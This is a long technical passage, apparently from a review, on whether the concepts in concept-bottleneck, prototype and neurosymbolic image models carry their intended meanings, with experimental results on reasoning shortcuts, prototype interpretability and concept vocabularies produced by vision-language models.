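The clearest evidence comes from the version of the parity task with no (even, odd) pairs in training. The next table shows the bottleneck model's results on the kinds of pair it had seen and on the missing kind.

| Added to training | Answers, familiar pairs | Answers, new pairs | Rules, familiar pairs | Rules, new pairs |
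| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99 | 1 | 55 | 47 |
| Rule training | 99 | 1 | 56 | 58 |
| All concept labels | 97 | 40 | 88 | 31 |
| Both | 97 | 97 | 95 | 69 |

With full concept labels, the model still scored only 40 on new pairs. The training answers don't determine the rule table's entries for 25 of the 100 digit pairs, those with an even digit followed by an odd one. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, ways to fill in these entries, and all of them fit the training data equally well, even if the encoder recognizes every digit perfectly. Poor recognition is unlikely to explain the low score, since every digit occurs in training in both positions and the encoder processes each image separately.

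The same thing can happen whenever concepts are correlated. Suppose every frame in a driving dataset that shows a red light also shows a pedestrian, and vice versa. Then "stop if there is a pedestrian" fits the data as well as the correct rule, even if the encoder detects red lights and pedestrians perfectly. A car that learns this rule will drive through a red light at an empty crossing.

Combining concept labels with rule training raised the answer score on new pairs to 97, but the rules still scored only 69 on those pairs, with a standard deviation of 27 points across five runs. Rule training also becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. A single Clevr object has 96 possible descriptions, so scenes of two to four objects have about 86 million. The researchers trained the rules on at most 500 sampled combinations, and what the models learned from those did not generalise.

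### Naming the concepts afterwards

Missing names may be only a minor inconvenience, because somebody can label a few hundred images after training, see which learned symbol goes with which concept, and attach the names. Deep Symbolic Learning did this, and the researchers needed the same step to score their models. The *Hungarian algorithm*, a standard method for pairing the items of two lists, finds the one-to-one assignment of symbols to names with the highest total correlation.

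This works when the encoder has only shuffled the concepts. One bottleneck model trained on digit addition learned a table in which symbol 0 combined with itself gave 8, and symbol 0 combined with symbol 1 gave 7, because symbol 0 stood for the digit 4 and symbol 1 for the digit 3. Matching all ten symbols to their digits turned the table into the ordinary addition table. In this case a reader could even recover the names from the learned table without annotations, as in the renaming test.

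Naming concepts afterwards can't work when the encoder has merged them. If one symbol covers all five even digits and another all five odd digits, the matching algorithm will still return an assignment, such as "4" for the first and "7" for the second. Those names are right for only two digits out of ten, and Deep Symbolic Learning's concept accuracy on the parity task was 20% after matching. No assignment can do better, because the encoder's output doesn't distinguish a 4 from a 6. Marconato and colleagues conclude that naming afterwards works only if the learned concepts match the intended ones up to reordering and reversible relabelling, which they consider unlikely to happen by chance.

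A user could reasonably name the symbols "even" and "odd". Intended semantics depend on which concepts the user intends, and the paper allows that vocabularies at different levels of detail may suit the same task. With all pairs in the training data, "the sum is odd if exactly one digit is odd" is a correct and readable rule. The driving model could likewise have a single concept called "reason to stop". But coarser concepts can't be used for tasks that need finer ones. An encoder that detects only "reason to stop" wouldn't work for an ambulance, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians.

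Matching can also fail when the encoder doesn't merge anything. Suppose its first concept is "red light" and its second is "exactly one of red light and pedestrian". All four situations get different concept values, and the rule "stop if either concept is on" is always right. If red lights are rare in the annotated images, the second concept will agree with "pedestrian" in nearly all of them, so it will get that name. The named rule then looks exactly like the correct one, but when a pedestrian crosses in front of a red light, the concept named "pedestrian" is off. Of the 24 ways to give four situations four different concept vectors, only the 8 with intended semantics have no concept that mixes red light and pedestrian.

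### Testing the named model

Developers can also use the researchers' scoring procedure as a test. Each of its two steps checks a different part of the model.

1. Match the learned concepts to names on annotated images, then look at the confusion matrix. Each symbol should correspond to one name across all combinations of the other concepts, rare ones included. If two intended concepts share a symbol, no choice of names will repair the model.
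2. Translate combinations of named concepts into the model's symbols, feed them to the rules without any image, and compare the answers with the correct ones. The combinations should include ones that were absent from training.

The second step is easy to do badly. In the parity model with full concept labels, the rules scored 88 on familiar pairs but 31 on the missing pairs, so they would have looked nearly right if the developer had tested only familiar pairs. This check requires no new images, so a developer can test a rare or dangerous combination without photographing it.

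The test requires someone who knows the right answer for each combination. This is easier than writing the rules, since a driving instructor can say whether to stop in a described situation without stating a complete traffic code. Covering all the combinations is harder. The researchers could check all 100 pairs of digits, but for the driving task they sampled 2,000 combinations of the 21 concepts, less than 0.1% of the total.

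## Rules over prototypes and network features

Some models illustrate their unnamed concepts with pictures. In a *prototype network*, each concept is a stored vector, the *prototype*, which the model displays as a patch of a training photograph. Its explanations take the form "this part of the image looks like that patch". The picture doesn't fully replace a name, because it shows users what the model compares the input with but not what makes the two patches similar for the model.

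### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known model of this kind, ProtoPNet. They trained it on the same 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used, with a species label for each photograph but no labels for wings, heads or other parts. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, turns the photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
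2. The model computes the squared distance d² between each cell's vector and each prototype. There are ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where the tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, only the highest of the 49 scores counts.
4. It adds up the 2,000 scores with a different set of weights for each species, and the species with the highest total is the answer. At the start of training, a species' own prototypes have a weight of 1 and all others have −0.5.

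In one of their examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Under the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Training pulls patches towards prototypes of the right species and pushes them away from the others. The model then replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, and that patch supplies the picture shown for the prototype. Chen and colleagues stress that the explanations are not made up afterwards, since the displayed scores are the numbers that the model adds up. They are right, so the rule premise holds, and the doubts concern the meaning premise.

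Other models put a decision tree on top of the prototypes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes one called ProtoTree. Each node of the tree has a prototype. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the prototype counts as present and the model takes one branch. Otherwise it takes the other. This repeats until the model reaches a species, so each path amounts to an if-then rule. The tree for the bird data has 511 decision nodes, but no path has more than ten decisions.

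### If prototype 17 and not prototype 4, then sparrow

Suppose one of these rules is "if prototype 17 and not prototype 4, then sparrow", and a prototype counts as present when its ProtoPNet score is above 3. A score above 3 means a squared distance below about 0.05. Written out in full, the rule is:

*Output "sparrow" if at least one of the 49 patch vectors lies within a squared distance of 0.05 of vector 17, and none lies within 0.05 of vector 4.*

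A reader learns that the answer depends on two tests and how they combine. The picture also gives one example of a patch that passes the first test, whereas the renamed driving rule had only bare tokens. But one example is compatible with many tests. Suppose the picture for prototype 17 shows a brown wing with two pale bars against grass. The prototype's vector could be close to those of other patches with pale bars, with brown feathers, or with feathers next to grass. A reader can't tell from the picture whether the rule covers a grey striped wing photographed against snow. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, likewise notes that it is unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour, shape or both.

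The negative half of the rule is even harder to apply by hand, because the reader would have to be sure that nothing in the photograph resembles patch 4, without being told what kind of resemblance counts.

Suppose someone names prototype 17 "striped wing". The computation stays the same, but the reader will draw new conclusions, for instance that the rule covers the grey wing on snow and that a plain brown wing won't satisfy it. Those conclusions may be false, so a rule that was merely uninformative can now mislead. But the name is also a definite claim, so someone can test it.

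A prototype with a single name may also match several different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split prototypes whose best-matching patches show such a mixture. It measures the problem by *purity*, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part. If a "wing" prototype has a purity of 80%, one in five of its patches shows something other than a wing. Even a purity of 100% wouldn't reveal whether the prototype responds to the wing's stripes or to its brown color.

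### Do people see the same similarity?

Early evidence comes from *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021), which argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the model scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person, and tested both directions.

In the first experiment, they took correctly classified photographs and added noise too faint for people to see, changing no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. They wanted to move a prototype's best match to an arbitrary place. In one case, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the bird's stomach afterwards, with a higher score than it had given the real head. They tested two versions of the network on 200 photographs, counting a success if the noise worked on at least one of the five strongest prototypes. The success rates were 99.5% and 93%. Training the networks to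 resist such noise reduced the rates to 34% and 27%, but also reduced the networks' accuracy from 76% and 80% to 56% and 59%.

Carefully designed noise misleads most neural networks, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The second experiment is more worrying. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice, and trained new models on the mixture of compressed and original photographs. The models classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when the photographs of the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. Scores for the strongest prototypes also dropped sharply. The models had evidently learned to use the artefacts, but a user looking at the matched patches would have seen only parts of birds.

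Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, brought the two accuracies within two points of each other but lowered accuracy on the compressed test set by a few points. A developer can use this remedy only if they know about the artefact. Hoffmann and colleagues think the risk is greatest in fields such as medical imaging, where people are less able to notice an odd match.

HIVE tested how much these explanations, and those from two methods that use heat maps, help people. Kim and colleagues recruited 950 participants online, 50 for each of 19 separate studies. They hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds.

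| Task | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a correct prediction | 73% | 66% | – |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 54% | 63% | – |
| Picked the right prediction out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% | 25% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions after seeing the explanations. For ProtoTree, their acceptance hardly depended on whether the prediction was right. They also rated how similar the matched patches looked, and for ProtoTree the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which is practically none. (ProtoPNet's scores are harder to compare across photographs, but Kim and colleagues found no significant agreement there either.)

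The poor results arose because participants had difficulty judging whether a prototype was present. They could follow a decision tree well enough, and answered 86.5% of the questions correctly in a check with a simple tree.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in the study had to give ratings on too fine a scale and could not see the activation values that the models use. The missing values matter for the four-option task, since anyone with the scores and weights could have added them up. But that would have tested arithmetic, and participants would still not have known why a patch scored highly.

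A better test would show people a new photograph and the prototypes, without scores, and ask them to predict which prototypes will match and what the model will answer. Kim and colleagues asked participants to predict the output, but only for the two heat-map methods. The prediction task would come closest to Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability, which compares the model's conclusions with those a user reaches independently.

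### Recognising birds by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, examined a newer model, ProtoViT, which uses a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network. They trained it to recognise birds, replaced each prototype with the closest match they found among patches from photographs of cars, and then did some fine-tuning. They also tried replacements from 13 bird species not in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of test birds that each of three versions classified correctly.

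| Network used | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

Two of the three versions lost less than three points with car prototypes. In one correct identification of a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important match was between the bird's eye and a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

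Any user would notice headlights in a bird classifier, but few would notice patches from the wrong species. Fine-tuning probably accounts for part of the accuracy, since the weights on the prototypes can adapt to the new pictures. The original prototype may also have responded to any round, shiny thing, including both eyes and headlights. That would support the objection, because the picture of an eye would then not have shown that the model was detecting eyes.

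The swap relies on tying each prototype to a patch of a photograph, a step that some prototype networks lack. Baniecki and Biecek also say that concept bottleneck models with labelled concepts can't be manipulated this way, because their training more tightly constrains what each concept stands for.

### Which pixels produce the score?

A prototype network usually also highlights the part of the input that matched. Each cell in ProtoPNet's grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the model enlarges the grid of scores into a heat map. But the layers before the grid mix information from neighbouring areas, so a cell's vector can depend on pixels far outside its own square. The heat map may highlight a bird's wing when the score depends partly on the branch below it. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and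 colleagues, 2023) calls this *spatial explanation misalignment*.

Their benchmark, which *ProtoQuant* (2026) also uses, changes everything in the image except the highlighted region, then measures how much the prototype's score and the model's accuracy fall. If the "striped wing" score drops sharply when only the background has changed, the wing alone didn't produce it. The changes are adversarial, meaning that an algorithm searches for the most damaging ones. A large drop therefore shows that pixels outside the region can affect the score, but they may have much less influence in ordinary photographs.

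The opposite test hides the named part and compares the result with hiding some other region. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) did this with the bird photographs for a concept bottleneck model, though the same test works for prototypes. The model has named concepts, and its concept scores are similarities between −1 and 1. Blurring the part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring random regions did.

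This evidence for the names weakens when the results are separated by part. When the model had learned from labels that were the same for every bird of a species, blurring the head lowered scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered them by 0.135. The scores depended on a particular place in the photograph, but that place was often the head even when the concept named something else. This is probably because the head identifies the species, and the species determines every label. An average over all parts would have hidden this, so the test needs a separate result for each part.

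Blurring also creates photographs unlike any in the training data, which can change the scores for reasons unrelated to the hidden part. Comparing the results with those for random regions corrects for some of this. FunnyBirds, a dataset that *ProtoQuant* uses, allows a cleaner test because its computer-generated birds consist of five separate parts that a researcher can swap or leave out.

Checking whether a prototype's name mentions the right part is easier but much less informative. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) took points that annotators had labeled with a part, such as "wing", and looked at the ten most similar named prototypes. At least one of the ten names contained the part for 66% of the points on birds and 84% on cars. The test is lenient because the other nine names may be wrong. It can also be too strict, because "solid orange feather" may correctly describe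 a wing without containing the word.

### Turning filters into predicates

An ordinary convolutional network has *filters* instead of prototypes, and each filter responds strongly wherever some learned pattern occurs. ERIC and NeSyFOLD turn these filters into *predicates*, statements that are true or false of an image, by comparing the overall strength of each filter's response with a threshold. They then learn logical rules that link these true and false values to the answers, such as "if filter 17 and not filter 4, then bedroom".

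Naming the filters is the last step. ERIC's developers chose each label themselves after looking at images that activated the filter, whereas NeSyFOLD automatically compares the activated areas with objects that annotators have outlined. If such rules only describe the original network, they also omit the strength of each filter's response, which the network's later layers use, and record only whether it passed a threshold.

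The automatic comparison resembles an older method, Network Dissection, which *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes. Network Dissection divides the area where a filter's response overlaps the annotated object by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the result is 60/140, or 0.43. The method names the filter after the object if this ratio is high enough over the whole dataset.

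Lee and colleagues also report findings that cast doubt on one-word names for filters. Some researchers could describe a filter better with a logical combination such as "(water or river) and not blue". If a rule uses such a filter and appears to have two conditions, it has several more inside its predicates. Other researchers found that a combination of filters represents a concept better than any single filter.

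### Testing a label on new images

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) used symbolic reasoning to choose labels for neurons, then tested the labels on new images. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchen, street and skyscraper, and tried to label the 64 neurons in a layer near the output. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A reasoning program then searched a hierarchy of about two million categories, taken from Wikipedia, for the description that best separated the two groups. The program works by logical deduction, so a person can trace how it arrived at each label.

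Nearly all the labels looked highly accurate on the images used to find them. Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and counted how many of the new pictures activated the neuron. The third column below shows the share of the original images that the label sorted correctly, and the last two show how often the neuron responded to new images.

| Neuron | Label | Original images sorted correctly | New images found with the label | Other new images |
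| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | building | 99.7% | 89% | 72% |
| 1 | crosswalk | 99.4% | 89% | 29% |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 99.2% | 89% | 16% |
| 43 | central reservation | 98.6% | 96% | 85% |
| 60 | paper towels, jar | 99.9% | 0% | 1% |

Neuron 60 had a near-perfect score on the original images, but none of the new pictures of paper towels and jars activated it, which shows why labels need to be tested on new images. Fourteen of the 64 neurons got no label because no image activated them. Of the 50 labelled neurons, 20 passed the main test, which required at least 80% of the images found using the label to activate the neuron.

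That criterion does not use the last column, so "building" passed even though its neuron also responded to 72% of the other pictures. If half of a set of photographs contain a building, knowing that this neuron is active for one of them raises the probability that it shows a building from 50% to only 55%. For the crosswalk neuron, the same calculation gives 75%. In a second test, on images set aside earlier, 19 of the 20 neurons responded significantly more strongly to images that matched their label, and "building" was the exception.

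The 72% probably overestimates false alarms. The other pictures came from searches for the remaining labels, which include "skyscraper" and "fire escape", and many of the pictures found with those two labels must show buildings. A careful test would have somebody check what is in the pictures. It would also include near misses, such as plain wings and striped things that aren't wings when testing "striped wing", because these expose a wrong name much better than random photographs do.

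Because of false alarms, Dalal and colleagues propose giving users an error rate with each label. They also show two ways to lower it. Requiring neurons 0 and 63 to be active together reduces the responses to other pictures from 72% to 43%, while 80% of the building pictures still pass. Raising the threshold for neuron 0 to 40% of its maximum reduces those responses to 12%, though some building pictures will then fail too. Either change would make a rule about buildings more reliable, but the predicate would then be more complicated than "neuron 0 is active".

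### Labels before training

The best solution to these problems is to attach names to the concepts before training. Andolfi and Giunchiglia, whose small even–odd example appeared earlier, do this with prototypes to prevent reasoning shortcuts. Their method needs at least one labelled image for each concept. The prototype for "4" is the average vector of the labelled 4s, and the closer a new image's vector is to that prototype, the higher the probability that the encoder assigns to 4. If the squared distance is 1 to the "4" prototype and 3 to the "9" prototype, and all the other prototypes are far away, the probability of a 4 is 0.88.

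The rules and answers train the encoder as before, but the labelled examples now tie each concept to its intended meaning. An encoder that read every 4 as a 5 would have to place new 4s closer to the labelled 5 than to the labelled 4, even though they look more like the 4. A ProtoPNet prototype has no comparable constraint. Its training determines only which species it belongs to, and a person has to guess from the picture what it represents.

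Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared their method with DeepProbLog on its own and with a version whose encoder was first trained on the same labelled images in the ordinary way. The numbers are F1 scores for the concepts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | No concept labels | Labels, ordinary encoder | Labels, prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, even–odd | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Kand-Logic | 25 | 91 | 94 |
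| BDD-OIA | 8 | 5 | 16 |

The first two tasks used a single labelled image per concept. The prototypes added little on the coloured shapes of Kand-Logic, where nearly all the improvement came from the labels, but they made a large difference on the digits. Every concept needs a labelled image, however. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one Kand-Logic concept without a label, the score fell from 94 to 65, and with two unlabelled it fell to 42.

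On real driving images, the concepts remained poor even with 126 fully labelled frames, possibly because the images don't fit an assumption in the method's theory. It has been proved that one labelled example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence, provided that all images of a concept cluster around a single prototype. Handwritten 4s look much alike, but frames that contain a pedestrian may have little else in common.

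Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. Their method stores combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules, gives more weight to those that fit the labelled examples, and trains the encoder towards them. On the even–odd task it classified 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the possible combinations without labelled examples. When they ran Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method ten times, it averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 17 points, because some runs still ended in shortcuts. A single labelled example therefore doesn't guarantee the right concept, and a developer should train more than once before trusting the result.

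In a second task, the model classified small sudoku boards of handwritten digits as valid or invalid. Removing the labelled examples lowered the score for whole boards from 88.5 to 32, although the model still read 90% of the digits correctly. At that accuracy, a model would read all 16 digits correctly on fewer than one board in five. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work.

A model with labelled prototypes still matches images to them by distances between vectors that people can't interpret. If all the labelled 4s came from one scanner, the encoder could use marks left by that scanner, much as ProtoPNet used the JPEG artefacts. But because each prototype's label is fixed in advance, a developer can measure how often the label is right on 4s from other scanners, and readers of the rule don't have to guess what the prototype was supposed to mean.

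## Concept names supplied by a language or vision model

Labelling even a few images per concept takes an expert's time, and somebody first has to decide which concepts the task needs. Many developers now leave both jobs to pretrained models. A language model proposes the concept names, and a *vision-language model*, trained on pictures paired with text, scores how well each image matches each name. As with labelled prototypes, the concepts have names before training starts, but the link between name and image now depends on a second network that nobody can interpret.

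### The label-free pipeline

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the best-known version. It needs a dataset with ordinary answer labels, such as bird species, and a *backbone*, an image network that somebody has already trained. The pipeline has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 answers three prompts for each class. They ask for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses.
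2. Filters delete names longer than 30 characters, names too close in meaning to a class or to another concept, and names that match no training image well. Without the filter for class names, the model could explain "sparrow" by "sparrow".
3. CLIP, the vision-language model, turns each image and each name into a vector. The score of image i for name j is the product of the two vectors, E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j), which is large when CLIP places the picture and the words close together.
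4. A new layer computes one weighted sum of the backbone's features per concept. Training adjusts the weights until each concept's values across the training images follow CLIP's scores for its name. If the match stays too weak, the pipeline drops the concept.
5. A linear layer learns the answers from the concept values, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The measure of fit in the fourth step standardises both sets of scores and then cubes them. An image three standard deviations above the mean in both sets therefore counts 729 times as much as an image one standard deviation above in both. The images that match a name most strongly largely determine what its concept learns.

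The bird model used 211 concepts and classified 74.3% of test photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for the standard network. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a model with 4,505 concepts reached 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network, and was the first concept bottleneck model to work at that scale.

### A successor from 2026

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes CBM-Suite, which keeps the GPT-3 names but changes most of the later steps. Before any training, it checks whether the vocabulary suits the images by converting each image's 100 highest scores into probabilities and computing their entropy. The entropy is low when a few names stand out and high when all fit about equally well. Next, a small network with a non-linear step between two layers learns to reproduce the vision-language model's scores.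 The answer layer then learns from both the correct answers and the outputs of an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. CBM-Suite reached 81.6% on ImageNet, although a stronger backbone probably accounts for much of the gain.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar pipeline to chest x-rays. It uses GPT-4o to propose findings and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to score them, then splits the scores into two clusters to produce yes-or-no labels. A filter removes names that match no training image well, but the clustering marks every remaining finding as present in some x-rays, even if no patient has it.

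### Bad names

These pipelines can fail in two ways. The language model may propose a name that makes no sense for the task, or the name may be good but the score may not track what it refers to.

Poor names are easy to find by reading the list. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-3's descriptions of food, including "a sour and spicy smell", which no photograph shows, and "webbed feet" for Peking duck. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reduced each dataset's vocabulary to 32 learned attributes. One bird attribute begins "male mallards have a green head", which names the species it is supposed to help identify.

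A fixed list of general concepts may work better than one generated for the task. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared the two on four image networks, and the general list gave accuracy two to three points higher on each. The paper attributes the difference to spurious and hallucinated associations in the generated lists. Long lists are also harder to inspect. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds one concept at a time, the one that best explains the model's current failures. It uses far fewer concepts and stays close to the accuracy of an ordinary network.

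The entropy check of Tapli and colleagues shows that good names aren't enough. The highest possible entropy for 100 scores is 4.61. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the GPT-3 names had an entropy of 3.66, and a list of terms from Roman law had 4.50. On the bird photographs, attributes people had chosen to describe birds scored 4.31, hardly better than the Roman law terms at 4.49. Some of this high entropy may be harmless, since many attributes apply to any one bird. But it could also mean that the vision-language model can't tell which attributes a particular bird has.

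### Comparing the scores with expert labels

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) tested the scores separately from the names in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, first released in 2025. They gave every model the vocabulary that human annotators had used, so badly chosen names could not explain any of the results. The three datasets were computer-generated scenes of simple objects (42 concepts), photographs of celebrities (39) and photographs of birds (112).

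They first compared labels from three pretrained models with the human annotations. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text description, Grounding DINO finds objects that match a description, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. In the table, the first number is precision, the percentage of the model's labels that agree with the annotators, and the second is recall, the percentage of the annotators' labels that the model reproduces.

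| Labels from | Simple objects | Celebrities | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

All three did worst on the simple objects, whose concepts are basic shapes and colours. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the photographs used in pre-training, since the pre-training data surely included the concepts. Whatever the cause, a developer can't use a concept's simplicity to predict how well a pretrained model will label it.

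Debole and colleagues then trained concept bottleneck models on such labels and compared the quality of the models' concepts with the quality of their answers. They report concept quality as AUC, the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it, so guessing gives 50%. Several of their values are well below 50%. The label-free model gets 31% on the simple objects, which taken literally would mean that it usually scored images without the concept higher. An overlapping team repeated the comparison in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) and found the same answer score for that model but a concept AUC of 72%, so the first study probably used a different measure from the one it names. The next table uses the later values and includes a fourth dataset of skin lesions. *VLG-CBM* (2024) is a pipeline that takes its labels from Grounding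 DINO.

| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple objects | Annotators | 99 | 99 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 96 | 72 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 49 | 68 |
| Celebrities | Annotators | 96 | 93 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 99 | 68 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 98 | 62 |
| Birds | Annotators | 69 | 97 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 67 | 45 |
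| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 60 | 91 |
| Skin lesions | Annotators | 68 | 91 |
| | CLIP (label-free) | 51 | 56 |
| | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 43 | 50 |

The first study's main finding also holds under the different measure: good answers are little evidence of good concepts. When predicting the recorded gender of people in celebrity photographs, both automatic pipelines gave better answers than the model with human labels, despite much worse concepts. They also had a stronger backbone, which may explain their lead. On birds, the label-free model's answers were nearly as good as the human-labelled model's, although its concept scores were no better than guesses. Its backbone had already learned to recognise those species, so the features entering the concept layer contained the answer whatever the concepts were called. VLG-CBM had twice the label-free model's concept AUC on the same birds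 but gave slightly worse answers.

Human annotations are an imperfect standard too. A single crowdworker labelled each photograph for the original bird annotations. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained classifiers directly on those annotations, and the classifiers identified only about 37% of the birds. When a pretrained model disagrees with the annotators, the annotators will sometimes be wrong.

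Treating the pretrained model's labels as the truth is riskier. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls CLIP's labels noisy, yet in its label-free experiments a simulated user corrects the model's concepts using those same labels. Such a test can only show how well a model reproduces CLIP, so it can't reveal a concept that CLIP gets wrong.

The kind of labelling error matters more than the number of errors. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that random mistakes in automatic labels can cancel out over a large training set, whereas consistent ones become part of the concept. Suppose a vision-language model labels dashcam images for the driving task. If it misses one red light in ten at random, the encoder can still learn what a red light is. If it labels an image "red light" whenever the car ahead brakes,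 the encoder will learn a concept that also covers brake lights, and more images labelled in the same way won't correct it.

### Replacing the names with random words

If a model's accuracy depends on the proposed concepts, replacing them with random words should lower it. Roth and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a simpler system that had no bottleneck. CLIP compared each image with phrases such as "a waffle, which has a round shape", and averaged the scores for each class. Over eight datasets, CLIP with class names alone classified 57.3% of images correctly. Adding GPT-3's descriptions raised this to 58.56%, and adding random words and characters instead raised it to 58.57%. Averaging over many phrasings apparently helped, regardless of their content.

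That result is a weak test of concept bottlenecks, though people often take it as evidence against them. The class name stayed in every phrase, so the descriptions could add only about one point. A bottleneck model removes the class names, so its predictions would depend entirely on the random words.

Tapli and colleagues found that bottleneck models with linear layers still classified more than 85% of images correctly on the 100-class ImageNet task, whether the concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings such as "yeoxs".

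A little algebra explains how. Suppose the backbone describes each image by two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and a good classifier for some class would compute 3a₁ − a₂. Let the concept layer contain two meaningless concepts from the Roman-law list, "jurisprudentes" = a₁ + a₂ and "fifth" = a₁ − a₂. The answer layer can then compute

"jurisprudentes" + 2 × "fifth" = (a₁ + a₂) + 2(a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ − a₂.

The model gives exactly the same answers as the ordinary classifier, but it explains them with words that don't meaningfully describe the image, such as "jurisprudential" and "fifth". Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear features, random concepts can be used to reconstruct the backbone's features exactly once there are as many concepts as independent directions in which those features vary. That number may be far smaller than the number of features.

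The reconstruction needs enough concepts per class, so limiting them makes it harder. If each class in the example could use only one concept, the answer layer could no longer compute 3a₁ − a₂. *VLG-CBM* introduced a measure for this, the *number of effective concepts*, based on how many non-zero weights the answer layer uses per class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extended it to count the concepts that contribute to each decision. They report that models with concepts chosen in advance often trail ordinary networks significantly once such limits apply. (Their own method finds features in a trained network first and has a multimodal language model name them afterwards.)

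Tapli and colleagues address this problem with a non-linear step in their concept encoder. With this step, random words lower the model's accuracy on the same task by about 25 points, so the choice of vocabulary affects the answers. Even with random words, the model must have done far better than the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Tapli and colleagues say their finished models need further checks for unnamed information in the scores.

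Random vocabularies have since become a routine baseline, for example in *Concept Flow Models* (2026). Passing the test is necessary for the names to explain the accuracy, but a wrong name can also pass. A "pedestrian" score that really responds to zebra crossings would easily beat a random word, because crossings help to predict when cars stop. The test also doesn't measure whether an individual score is accurate. CLIP may recognise yellow beaks perfectly well even if the classifier would be just as accurate without them.

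### Prompted models as concept encoders

Larger models can supply the concepts without training a separate encoder. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, call this *neurosymbolic prompting*. Given the input and a prompt, a general-purpose model such as Gemini outputs the symbols, and a hand-written program derives the answer from them. They compared this method with systems such as Scallop, which train an encoder through the program using only the final answers as labels.

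In one task, the program identifies a plant from its leaf by following a decision tree from a forestry database. The symbols are the leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one leaf, Gemini reported a smooth edge and the program named the wrong species. Scallop's encoder reported a finely serrated edge and the program named the right species, but any serration is hard to see in the photograph. Stein and colleagues use the term *symbol hallucination* for when the encoder outputs symbols that lead the program to the right answer but don't appear to be in the input.

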